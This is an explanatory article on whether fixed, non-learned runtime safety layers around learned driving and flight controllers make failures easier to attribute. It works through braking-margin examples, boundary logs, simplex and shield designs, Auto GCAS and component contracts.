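# Do Non-Learned Safety Layers Make AI Failures Easier to Attribute Afterwards?

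## What is being compared, and what counts as attributing a failure?

Failure attribution means establishing, after a harm, which parts, inputs or decisions caused it. Aviation and rail investigators have long done this, but machine learning has made it harder. An investigator can read the rules that a conventional machine follows, but the behaviour of a neural network steering a car depends on numerical weights set by training, which nobody wrote as instructions. Some engineers therefore place fixed, checkable limits around such a network to prevent accidents. Whether these limits also make the remaining accidents easier to explain is a separate question, and explaining an actual crash means answering several narrower ones.

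In one deliberately bare scenario, a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a young girl, Molly, who is alone on a crossing. There are no witnesses. The Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised the scenario as a counterpoint to the "trolley problem" debates about whom a car ought to hit. A focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, then adopted it. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) describes what different people would have to find out.

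The engineer who built the car is looking for something to repair, and so needs to know whether and when the car observed Molly, whether the software classed her as a pedestrian, what it predicted she would do next, how good that prediction was, and what else it was tracking at the time. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a regulator can demand information from the company behind the car, both to assess whether the company met its regulatory requirements and to investigate "whether, how or why" the car did a particular thing. Molly's family want to know what happened to her, who will pay for her care, and whether anybody will be held accountable.

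The public expects the car itself to supply much of this. Balcombe (2022), the chair of the ITU group, presented survey results in which 96% of respondents expected the software to recall whether it had detected Molly, and 91% whether it had detected her as a human. Some 73% expected a ban on driving software that lacked such recall. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a similar requirement in IEEE P7001, a transparency standard that sorts its requirements by audience. For incident investigators, it requires an event data recorder, or "black box". But a recorder can only store what the software produces, and while some designs already pass "pedestrian detected" from one part to another, others need not produce anything like it.

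### Two separate design choices

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. An end-to-end system has one trained model between the sensors and the action, with no fixed interfaces in between. For example, it may take in images and output steering and acceleration commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives ALVINN as an early example, a 1989 vehicle whose three-layer network turned camera and laser input directly into a steering direction. A modular system divides the work among parts, usually perception, prediction, planning and control, which pass each other readable messages. In Kapse's example, a perception module typically passes on a box around each object and a label identifying it.

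A modular system can still contain learned modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) note in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that each module may combine signal processing, computer vision and machine learning. So an investigator might learn from a modular car's log that the perception module never reported a pedestrian, then find that the module is itself a neural network.

A safety layer is a non-learned component that checks the actions a learned component proposes and can block, change or replace them. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, has a small working example around a steering model that learned from human driving. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes separate safety code, on a device that links the software to the car, which controls whether control messages may go through. Pressing the brake always shuts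 them off. The company's *Safety* page also describes a limit on how sharply the car may move. Even at maximum actuation, a sideways shift of one metre takes 0.9 seconds, so that an attentive driver has time to react.

Whether a system is modular or end-to-end is a separate question from whether it has a safety layer, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Kapse holds that a modular design makes errors easier to trace to a specific module. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) agree in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and add that an end-to-end model is harder to explain because it has no explicit parts. Both papers also warn that errors pass down a pipeline, so that a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path, which may end in a collision. None of this evidence concerns safety layers. Hobbs,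 Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the assurance mechanism as "entirely agnostic" to the structure of the controller it supervises, so engineers can put a layer around an end-to-end model as readily as around a pipeline. A pipeline can also lack a safety layer, if its planner's choice goes to the controls with no independent check.

Both end-to-end and modular designs have versions with safety layers. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack". Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a modular system in which large pretrained models help build an explicit description of the scene, symbolic reasoning works on that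 description, and a monitor can hand control to a simple verified controller.

| | Without a safety layer | With a safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| **End-to-end** | One trained model drives the controls directly. Example: ALVINN. | One trained model drives, and a fixed part can restrain or replace its output. Example: NVIDIA DRIVE AV in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. |
| **Modular** | Parts pass readable messages, and the planner's choice goes straight to the controls. Example: the plain perception-to-control pipeline. | The same pipeline, with a fixed check on the action it proposes. Example: a planner under a monitor that can switch to a verified controller. |

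Commercial systems do not always fit a cell. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's model as neither purely modular nor purely end-to-end, and mentions a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories the model generates. The post does not specify whether that layer has learned components, and only a non-learned layer would count as a safety layer in the sense above. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's FSD V12 replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network. That puts it in the top row, but its column is unclear because a single network can still have fixed limits on steering or braking around it.

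The two choices give an investigator different evidence. Modules create several boundaries inside the driving software, with a message at each, while a layer creates one boundary near the end, between what the software proposed and what the car did. If Molly's car ran an end-to-end model inside a layer, the layer's log could show that the model proposed to keep going, but not whether the model had detected a child, unless the designers had made it output its detections separately.

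### Which part, why, and whose decision

If the records show that the car never classed Molly as a pedestrian, and that planning and braking worked correctly on the information they received, investigators have found the part that first departed from what it should have done, but not why it did so. ITU notes that children are smaller than adults and so harder for sensors to detect; perhaps the training data included few children. Or perhaps the problem was with a sensor. ITU suggests that the carmaker must then work out whether the sensor malfunctioned or the carmaker's engineers misused it, and that the supplier may have to investigate its own manufacturing, software or suppliers.

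Either explanation probably traces back to a decision, such as releasing the car after tests that included too few children. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) place much of an investigator's work at this level. They list an investigator's standard questions as what happened, why it happened, and what must change. They also want the inquiry to cover every defence that might have stopped the accident, from alarms and backup systems to training, management and regulation.

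Explanations of the same failure at different levels can look like accounts of different events. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions about a flight-control system, a culture of concealment, and Boeing's influence over its own regulator. Boeing's statement on its settlement with the Department of Justice pointed to the conduct of two former employees. ITU compares the two accounts and warns that readers could take Boeing's statement to mean that removing two people had solved the problem.

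Asking which part "departed from what it should have done" assumes that somebody has specified what each part should do. Even then, NVIDIA's safety report points out that a hazard can be present with no malfunction. It gives the example of perception, where designers must make failures to detect a pedestrian sufficiently rare. Such a specification allows some misses, and if Molly was one of them, no part departed from what it should have done. An end-to-end model usually lacks even that much internal specification, because the only available standard is for the driving as a whole.

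All of this is causal attribution, the search for what made the difference between harm and no harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have defined it formally. Causal attribution does not settle moral responsibility. ITU's report argues that even if investigators could trace the collision to an individual software engineer's code, it would be unethical to hold that engineer responsible unless the engineer acted maliciously. Accountability is narrower still. ITU takes it to mean the duty to explain what happened and one's own role in it, and *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) cites the scholar Richard Mulgan for the view that people can share responsibility but not accountability.

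Legal liability can also diverge from causation in the other direction. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018 lets an injured person claim through insurance instead of bringing a product liability case against the manufacturer. Molly's family could receive compensation even if no one had yet determined who was ultimately responsible.

Official investigators deliberately separate finding causes from assigning blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board's rules (2022) have it determine "probable causes" in proceedings that are not for settling rights, liabilities or blame. Section 61 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which did not take effect immediately, gives British inspectors the job of understanding and reducing risk, and excludes establishing blame or liability from that job. Winfield and colleagues give a practical reason from airlines and hospitals, where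 staff report safety problems more openly when nobody will use the information to discipline them.

Technical writing sometimes skips the distinction. The 2021 paper *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* describes a hypothetical collision between an automated car and another vehicle as both turn left at a junction. It proposes that a stored history of explanations would show which one took the wrong action, and that financial responsibility could then be assigned. But knowing which vehicle acted wrongly isn't enough to determine who should pay. The automated car may have acted wrongly because of a supplier's sensor, and the law may make an insurer pay whatever the history shows.

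### The case for layers and the case against

The argument for safety layers starts with the difficulty of explaining a failure without one. In 2016, after two Tesla crashes, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* quoted Karl Iagnemma, a research scientist at MIT, who called the output of an end-to-end driving system "a fairly inscrutable function". A layer doesn't make that function easier to understand, but it gives investigators something else to examine. If engineers have verified the layer, and the conditions they assumed held at the time of the crash, investigators can rule out whole classes of explanation. The layer can also record what the network proposed and what the car did instead. Zheng and colleagues argue that a monitor working on explicit descriptions of the scene lets people link a violation to particular objects, events and assumptions,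 rather than only to neural activations. Because someone wrote down the layer's limit before the crash, the parties also have a standard that none of them invented afterwards.

However, a layer is one more thing that can go wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes drawbacks of two common designs. Filters that adjust commands can introduce chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, while designs that switch to a backup controller must limit the main controller's freedom to what the backup's certified safe region allows. A crash may then come from the network, the layer, or the interaction between them, and the last two are impossible in a car without a layer. The layer's written standard may also have little to do with the harm. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework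 for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing methods focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. openpilot's two main requirements assume an attentive driver and do not mention pedestrians at all. If a layer like that records no violations, that is no evidence about whether the car registered Molly. Investigators may also blame the wrong component. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they did not fully control. Readable components could attract blame similarly if investigators under pressure for an answer settle on the part whose log they can follow, without examining the network that proposed the action.

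## How does a fixed safety layer work, and what record does it leave?

A safety layer sits between the learned component and the controls and repeats one small check many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call the main controller's proposed action u_des, the desired input, and the action that reaches the machine u_act, the actual input. The layer reads the machine's current state and u_des, then outputs u_act. It must keep the machine safe, and within that limit it should keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. When the two differ, the layer has intervened, so a log of both values shows exactly when each intervention happened.

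### What the layer counts as safe

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. The constraint set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. A layer that checked only this set would act too late, because the car can still be in the set when it can no longer avoid a crash, as in Hobbs and colleagues' example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour.

Layers therefore work with a smaller set, the safe set, which contains only states from which the machine can keep satisfying the constraint forever. This set is forward invariant under a control law (a rule that picks the action for each state), meaning that a machine that starts inside the set and follows the law never leaves it. The law must be one the machine can physically carry out, such as braking as hard as its brakes allow.

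For a car at distance d from the wall, travelling at speed v, with maximum braking a, stopping takes v²/(2a). The margin is what remains:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The constraint set is every state with d ≥ 0, where d is the distance to the wall. The safe set is every state with h ≥ 0, where h is d minus the distance the car needs to stop. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 m to stop. At 30 m from the wall it has not hit anything, but h is −3.3 m and no command can prevent the collision. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same braking rule for a ground rover among obstacles.

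Full braking keeps the car inside the safe set because it stops h from falling. Let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, while the stopping distance changes at the rate vu/a, so h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a). Under full braking, u equals −a, so d and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate and h stays constant. At a steady speed, u is zero and h falls at the rate v, which at 20 m/s is 2 m every tenth of a second.

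### One cycle, and the record of a successful stop

In the simplest algorithm in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the layer predicts what state the car will be in one time step after u_des is applied. If that state is in the safe set, the layer passes u_des unchanged. Otherwise it sends a backup command, which here is full braking. If the layer's model of the car is right, a car that starts in the safe set can never leave it, because the layer passes only commands that keep the car in the set, and the backup command always leads from one safe state to another.

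Now let the car start 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with a neural network that keeps proposing a steady speed and a layer that checks every 0.1 s. The boundary record is the log kept at the layer: the state it saw, the action proposed, the action taken and the reason for any change. Selected rows look like this, with distances in metres and accelerations in m/s²:

| Time (s) | d | v (m/s) | h | u_des | h one step later under u_des | u_act | Reason |
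|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 40.00 | 20.0 | 6.67 | 0 | 4.67 | 0 | Passed |
| 0.1 | 38.00 | 20.0 | 4.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 0 | Passed |
| 0.2 | 36.00 | 20.0 | 2.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | Passed |
| 0.3 | 34.00 | 20.0 | 0.67 | 0 | −1.33 | −6 | Replaced: h would be negative |
| 0.4 | 32.03 | 19.4 | 0.67 | 0 | −1.27 | −6 | Replaced: brake latched |
| 2.6 | 3.87 | 6.2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.05 | −6 | Replaced: brake latched |
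| 3.7 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | At rest, brake held |

The car stops 0.7 m short of the wall. The row at 2.6 s depends on when the layer returns control to the network. By then the car has slowed so much that one more step at its current speed would leave h just above zero, so the check alone would return control. This layer is latched, which means the backup stays in control until a separate release condition is met, in this case that the car has stopped. An unlatched layer would return control at 2.6 s, brake again a step later, and stop the car less than a centimetre from the wall. Its record would show three interventions in one approach, and an investigator who didn't know the release rule could mistake them for three separate errors by the network.

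From this table alone, an investigator could tell that the layer had registered the wall from the start and that the network proposed a steady speed at every check, including the one at 34 m, when another step would have made a collision unavoidable. The investigator could also tell that the brakes performed as the layer's model assumed, because h stayed at 0.67 m throughout the braking. If a car hit the wall despite its layer, the investigator would have to find out which assumption had failed. But the table doesn't show why the network kept proposing a steady speed. It may not have detected the wall, or it may have planned to brake too late for the car to stop in time.

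The rows marked "Passed" also matter because a log of interventions alone would begin at 0.3 s, and a reader could not tell whether the network had been slowing down earlier and then changed course.

The entry at 0.3 s is so informative because this safe set is as large as physics allows, but the safe set for a more complicated machine is usually smaller than that. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, explain that verification tools overestimate where a machine might go, so the region they can prove safe is too small and the layer intervenes more often than necessary. With such a region, "replaced" means only that the layer could no longer guarantee safety, not that the network's action would have caused a crash.

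Engineers often cannot write the safe set as a formula. An implicit layer instead simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state, and passes u_des only if the simulated path stays within the constraints and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. This layer has no single margin h to log, so an investigator checking its decision afterwards would need the simulated path or enough data to recompute it.

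### Layers that switch controllers

The switching design descends from the simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, which pairs an advanced, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified sorter does the work, and a checker confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified sorter takes over. With a physical machine, it may be impossible to check whether a command is correct, but the layer can check whether the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. The layer rejects a command that might lead to instability and allows any other, even without confirming that it is correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its sophisticated flight software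 should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747, can stabilise.

In the traditional version, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. The record therefore contains at most one switch, with the advanced controller responsible for every command before it and the baseline for every command after it. This record is about as clear as one can be for attribution, but the machine loses its better controller after a single bad proposal.

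Neural Simplex, the design that Phan and colleagues propose, returns control to the network when a simulation of the next several steps shows no new switch to the baseline, or when the machine is far enough from the boundary. While the baseline is in control, the network keeps running in "shadow mode", proposing actions that the machine does not execute. At each step, a training module simulates where the proposed action would have led and penalises the network heavily if the baseline could not have recovered from there.

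Retraining the network after a switch both helps and hinders an investigation. The training samples record what the network would have done after control had switched away from it, and where one step of that would have led. An ordinary boundary record may not include this. But retraining also changes the network's weights, so unless the system saves a copy at the moment of the switch, investigators cannot rerun the network that made the bad proposal on the same input.

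The adaptive design of Maderbacher and colleagues creates a similar problem in the layer itself. After a switch, the system analyses the states that the rejected command would have reached. If it can prove that the baseline would have kept the system safe from there, it adds those states to the safe region and does not interfere the next time. The same proposal in the same state may therefore be rejected at first and accepted later, so a record from such a layer is hard to interpret without a copy of the safe region as it stood at the time. Maderbacher and colleagues also point out that the original simplex work and many later papers assume a verified baseline and correct switching logic. A log entry that reads "switched to verified controller" is therefore only as reliable as the verification that was actually done.

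*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement for a verified baseline controller. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machines.) The advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller builds a sequence that starts with that command and is meant to end in a safe state, such as a car stopped at the side of the road. A decision module checks the sequence while the machine is running. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and executes its first command. If it fails, the module continues with the last sequence that passed. Safety depends only on always having a checked sequence stored, so it holds whatever the two controllers output.

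With this design, it is no longer obvious which component caused an intervention. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: its commands are always recoverable, the baseline always finds a safe continuation when one exists, and the decision module always accepts a safe sequence. An override therefore shows that at least one of these conditions failed, but not which. The advanced controller may have made a good proposal that the baseline failed to complete, or the check may have run out of time. To be useful, the record must include the proposed sequence and a reason code that separates "unsafe" from "not finished in time".

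### Shields, and filters that adjust

In reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error using rewards, a safety layer is often called a shield. A shield rejects or modifies individual actions but leaves the learned controller in charge, which is how Zheng and colleagues distinguish shielding from switching. If a machine has finitely many states and actions, engineers can compute the shield automatically from a model of the machine and a written specification. The shield's record is a list of corrected actions, which can show whether a controller kept proposing unsafe actions in the same kind of situation.

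Shields can also operate during training, which may help explain why a controller fails later. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms and a million time steps. In one version, the shield replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for proposing the unsafe action. They tested the networks without the shield from 1,000 random starting states. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every test run, while the penalised networks never did. This was one small task, but it gives investigators a reason to ask whether a shield was present in training. A network may propose dangerous actions because the shield kept it from learning what they lead to.

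Other layers do not switch. One type, which Hobbs and colleagues call an active set invariance filter, solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the action closest to u_des that satisfies a safety condition. The condition limits how fast the margin h may shrink by requiring its rate of change to be at least −α(h), where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The limit therefore tightens as the margin gets smaller, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all.

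In the wall example, the condition becomes −v(1 + u/a) ≥ −α(h). If the designer chooses α(h) = 3h, the highest acceleration the filter allows is a(3h/v − 1). At 40 m this limit is zero, so the filter lets the network hold its speed. The limit is −1.8 m/s² at 38 m and about −3.0, −3.9 and −4.5 m/s² at the next three checks. The switching layer changed nothing until 34 m, then braked at the full 6 m/s².

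Hobbs and colleagues count this smoothness as an advantage, because abrupt switching can wear out parts and make the ride unpleasant. But it also makes an investigator's job harder. If the log holds only the actions taken, a sudden −6 is easy to recognise as the backup command, because the backup can issue only that command, but a gentle −1.8 could equally have come from the network. Logging both u_des and u_act fixes that. Even then, there is no single moment of handover, so someone has to decide how large a difference between the two counts as an intervention. In a car that also steers, each adjusted command depends on both the network's proposal and the layer's limit, so neither alone explains the car's path.

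### A layer in service: Auto GCAS

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on these jets for less than two years, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

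Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as an implicit simplex design in which the main controller is a human pilot. The system has one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. It repeatedly projects the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with the terrain. According to AFRL, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It takes control when the projected path meets the terrain plus a buffer, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They used the results to set a design limit, under which a recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

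The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last of three priorities, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance, and it also affects what investigators can infer when the system doesn't activate. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessively high angle of attack, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can choose between two levels of protection, interrupt a recovery, or switch the system off. So if an aircraft hits the ground without the system activating, a faulty prediction is only one of many possible explanations. One of the published requirements is that the system record data about each activation. To explain why it never activated, investigators would also need a record of its mode, the pilot's settings and the condition of its subsystems.

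The 2016 rescue has the same limitation as the wall example. The layer tested the aircraft's path against the terrain, and the result would have been the same whether the pilot was unconscious or distracted, so explaining the dive required other evidence.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and reports that the F-35 received the technology in 2019. The accident it is meant to prevent, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that Super Hornets and Growlers will get the system next, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской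 системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will soon have it too. The pilot rescues are good evidence that a fixed layer can work in service, but weaker evidence about learned controllers, because someone can ask a surviving pilot what happened.

### Runtime assurance around learned controllers in 2026

The standards body ASTM has published a standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. Its first version followed the simplex pattern, and Hobbs and colleagues note that a second allowed for filters. For learned flight controllers, much of the detailed evidence comes from simulation. Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 F-16s crossing a circle under neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided without the safety layer, but with it all 15 kept 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.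 Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that AI flew a real, modified F-16 into position to intercept another jet, steering by data from its infrared sensor. That flight does not show how well a safety layer around the AI would help explain a failure.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA and openpilot already place fixed software around learned driving on the road. Research designs specify more fully what the layer guarantees. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) puts a lidar-based layer around TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model, in a simulator. The layer uses geometry to detect obstacles and is guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the model misses an obstacle that matters, the layer brakes.

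A record from this layer could show whether the model missed an obstacle that the layer detected, which is one of the questions about Molly, the girl on the crossing. Although the model is end-to-end, it happens to expose its obstacle detections, so the layer can compare them with its own. The layer detects obstacles without classifying them, so the record could not show whether the model took her for a person. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still, so it did not cover Molly if she was walking. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing road users as an open problem.

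The design also makes the layer depend partly on the network. Earlier versions braked for obstacles anywhere in view, which made them overcautious. Synergistic Simplex lets the layer use the network's estimate of where the lanes are, so that it brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee when obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. If lane detection fails as well, the network's error can also corrupt the layer's decision. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error reaches the driving decision directly, f₂ the same for an obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that a lane error corrupts the layer. When both detectors are wrong, the probability of a system failure is f₁ with the older layer and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new one. That is still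 no higher than with no layer, but the added term describes cases in which the layer's log shows a wrong decision caused by an error in the network. To trace the decision to that error, the record must include the lane estimate that the layer used.

Through a second link in the same design, the layer sends the violated constraint back to the driving software and requests a new proposal instead of overriding at once. The action taken may then be the original proposal, the revised one or the layer's own, so the record has to show which one it was. TransFuser++ cannot accept such constraints because it is end-to-end, so Bansal and colleagues tested this link separately, on a system with a distinct planner.

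The *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* extends a layer's checks to high-level commands, testing whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Investigators could use a log of those checks to trace a failure to a bad route decision made long before any collision check came into play. Zheng and colleagues, whose proposed system also relies on a simplex layer, argue that operators need to know why an intervention happened, which assumption failed and whether the safe controller has taken over. They say that how to provide this information still needs research.

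## What does a broken guarantee tell an investigator?

The guarantee held in the wall example, but much of the case that layers aid attribution depends on what happens when a guarantee fails. A safety proof is meant to show that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ all hold, harm of type H cannot occur. If H occurs anyway and the proof contains no mistake, at least one assumption was false. The investigator therefore starts with a finite checklist of assumptions that the designers wrote before the accident.

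For the wall layer, H is the car hitting the wall, and the checklist has five entries:

- Physical model: the car starts inside the safe set, it moves as the equations predict, and nothing else pushes it.
- Sensors: the distance and speed readings are correct.
- Actuators: the brakes deliver 6 m/s² on command.
- Timing: the check runs every 0.1 s.
- Implementation: the code computes what the proof describes.

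The neural network is not on the list, because the layer's guarantee does not depend on what the network proposes. An investigator can therefore find out why the guarantee failed without interpreting the network's weights. If a car has no such layer, and nobody has proved any particular harm impossible in it, an investigator has no comparable starting point.

If somebody was harmed but H did not occur, every assumption may have been true. In that case the specification was too narrow, and the investigator's next question is why the people who wrote it left that harm out.

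### Three failed runs at the wall

In each run below, the record starts at a reading of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the network keeps proposing a steady speed, and the layer starts braking at a reading of 34 m. The top row shows the successful stop for comparison.

| Run | Time (s) | d as read (m) | v (m/s) | h (m) | u_act (m/s²) | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful stop | 0.4 | 32.03 | 19.4 | 0.67 | −6 | |
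| Wet road | 0.4 | 32.02 | 19.6 | 0.01 | −6 | Speed fell by 0.4 m/s, not 0.6 |
| Wet road | 0.5 | 30.08 | 19.2 | −0.64 | −6 | h is negative despite full braking |
| Sensor error | 2.4 | 5.23 | 7.4 | 0.67 | −6 | None yet |
| Sensor error | 2.5 | 5.00 | 0.0 | 5.00 | −6 | The car stopped dead with 5 m apparently left |
| Struck from behind | 3.7 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0 | None: the guarantee held |

On the wet road the brakes reach only 4 m/s². The car needs 50 m to stop, has 34 m, and hits the wall at 11.3 m/s. The first sign is in the row at 0.4 s, where the speed has dropped 0.2 m/s less than it should have under the layer's command of −6 m/s². Measurement noise could hide that shortfall in one row, but it grows by 0.2 m/s at every check and reaches 2 m/s after a second of braking.

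In the sensor run, every distance reading is 5 m too long. The car is actually 35 m from the wall when the record begins and 29 m away when the layer brakes, and it hits the wall at 7.2 m/s. Until the impact, the record is identical to that of the successful stop. The margin h never goes negative, because the layer calculates it from the faulty reading. Only the row after the impact reveals the error. If the crash destroyed the recorder before it recorded that row, the investigator would have to compare the last reading, 5.23 m, with the fact that the car had reached the wall.

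In the last run, the car stops 0.7 m short and a following van hits it. No row is wrong, since h has no term for traffic behind. The layer may still have contributed to the collision. It braked at full force after a steady approach, and a gentler stop might have given the van's driver time to react. If the van had pushed the car into the wall, H would have occurred. The record would then show d shrinking while the brake was on, which contradicts the assumption that nothing else pushes the car.

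The two remaining entries on the checklist, a missed check and a coding error, can also show up in the log. If the layer misses the check at 0.3 s, the timestamps jump from 0.2 s to 0.4 s, braking starts at 32 m, and the car crashes at 4 m/s. A coding error could appear as a row in which the predicted h is negative but the recorded reason is "Passed".

### What the checklist leaves open

The proof alone shows only that at least one of its assumptions was false. Five assumptions can be false in 31 combinations. The record narrows these down, but one false assumption may not be enough to cause a crash. If the sensor reads only half a metre too far, the car still stops 17 cm from the wall. If the sensor is accurate but the brakes reach 5.9 m/s² instead of 6, the car stops 10 cm away. With both defects, it hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. An investigator who stopped at the first false assumption would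 have found a defect that was harmless by itself.

The checklist also leaves out the network's part in the crash. The u_des column contains zeros in all the runs, as it did in the successful stop. If the network had braked early enough, the car would have stopped despite the wet road or the faulty sensor. Its proposals are therefore a but-for cause of both collisions, and a carmaker that repaired only the sensor would still have a network that does not brake for walls. However, the proposals cannot be the reason the guarantee failed. The exception is a layer that uses information from the network, as Synergistic Simplex does with lane estimates, because the accuracy of the network's output then becomes one of the guarantee's assumptions.

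The argument also depends on the investigator being able to check the assumptions afterwards. A wet road may be dry by the time the investigator arrives. The record shows that braking fell short, but worn brake pads could produce the same log entries as a wet road. The sensor assumption is even harder to check, because a log that takes its distances from one sensor cannot show whether that sensor was wrong, so the investigator needs a second measurement, such as camera footage or marks on the road. Checking the implementation requires a saved copy of the code that was running at the time.

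Designers can also weaken the assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant departure from the model invalidates guarantees derived from it, and describe models that allow for a range of uncertainty. A wall layer that assumed only 4 m/s² of braking would have kept its guarantee on the wet road, but it would have had to start braking about 50 m from the wall on dry roads too. The car in the example was first recorded at 40 m, so it would have been outside the safe set from the first row.

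### Contracts between components

Engineers can extend this reasoning from one layer to a whole system by giving each component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) gives each contract one of three verdicts: ACTIVE if its assumptions and guarantees both held, FAIL if the assumptions held but a guarantee did not, and IDLE if an assumption was false. A component whose contract is IDLE cannot be blamed, because the contract required nothing of it in those conditions.

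In the sensor run, the sensor's verdict is FAIL and the layer's is IDLE. In the wet-road run, the verdicts depend on what the brake supplier guaranteed. If the supplier guaranteed 6 m/s² on any road, the brakes get FAIL. If the guarantee covered only dry roads, the brakes and the layer both get IDLE, and no component has failed. The fault then lies with whoever combined a layer that needed 6 m/s² on every road with brakes guaranteed to provide it only on dry ones.

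Two contracts can also conflict, which *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) defines as there being no behaviour that satisfies both. The paper also notes that a violation can occur without any party causing it. Under its definitions, a violation is guaranteed to lead to blame only if the contracts do not conflict and do not require anything impossible.

Graebener and colleagues' method starts from the system-level guarantee that failed, finds the component guarantees it depends on, and checks them against the log. If a component broke its guarantee, the method checks that component's assumptions. If they all held, the search ends at that component, but if one was false, the search moves to whichever component should have made it true.

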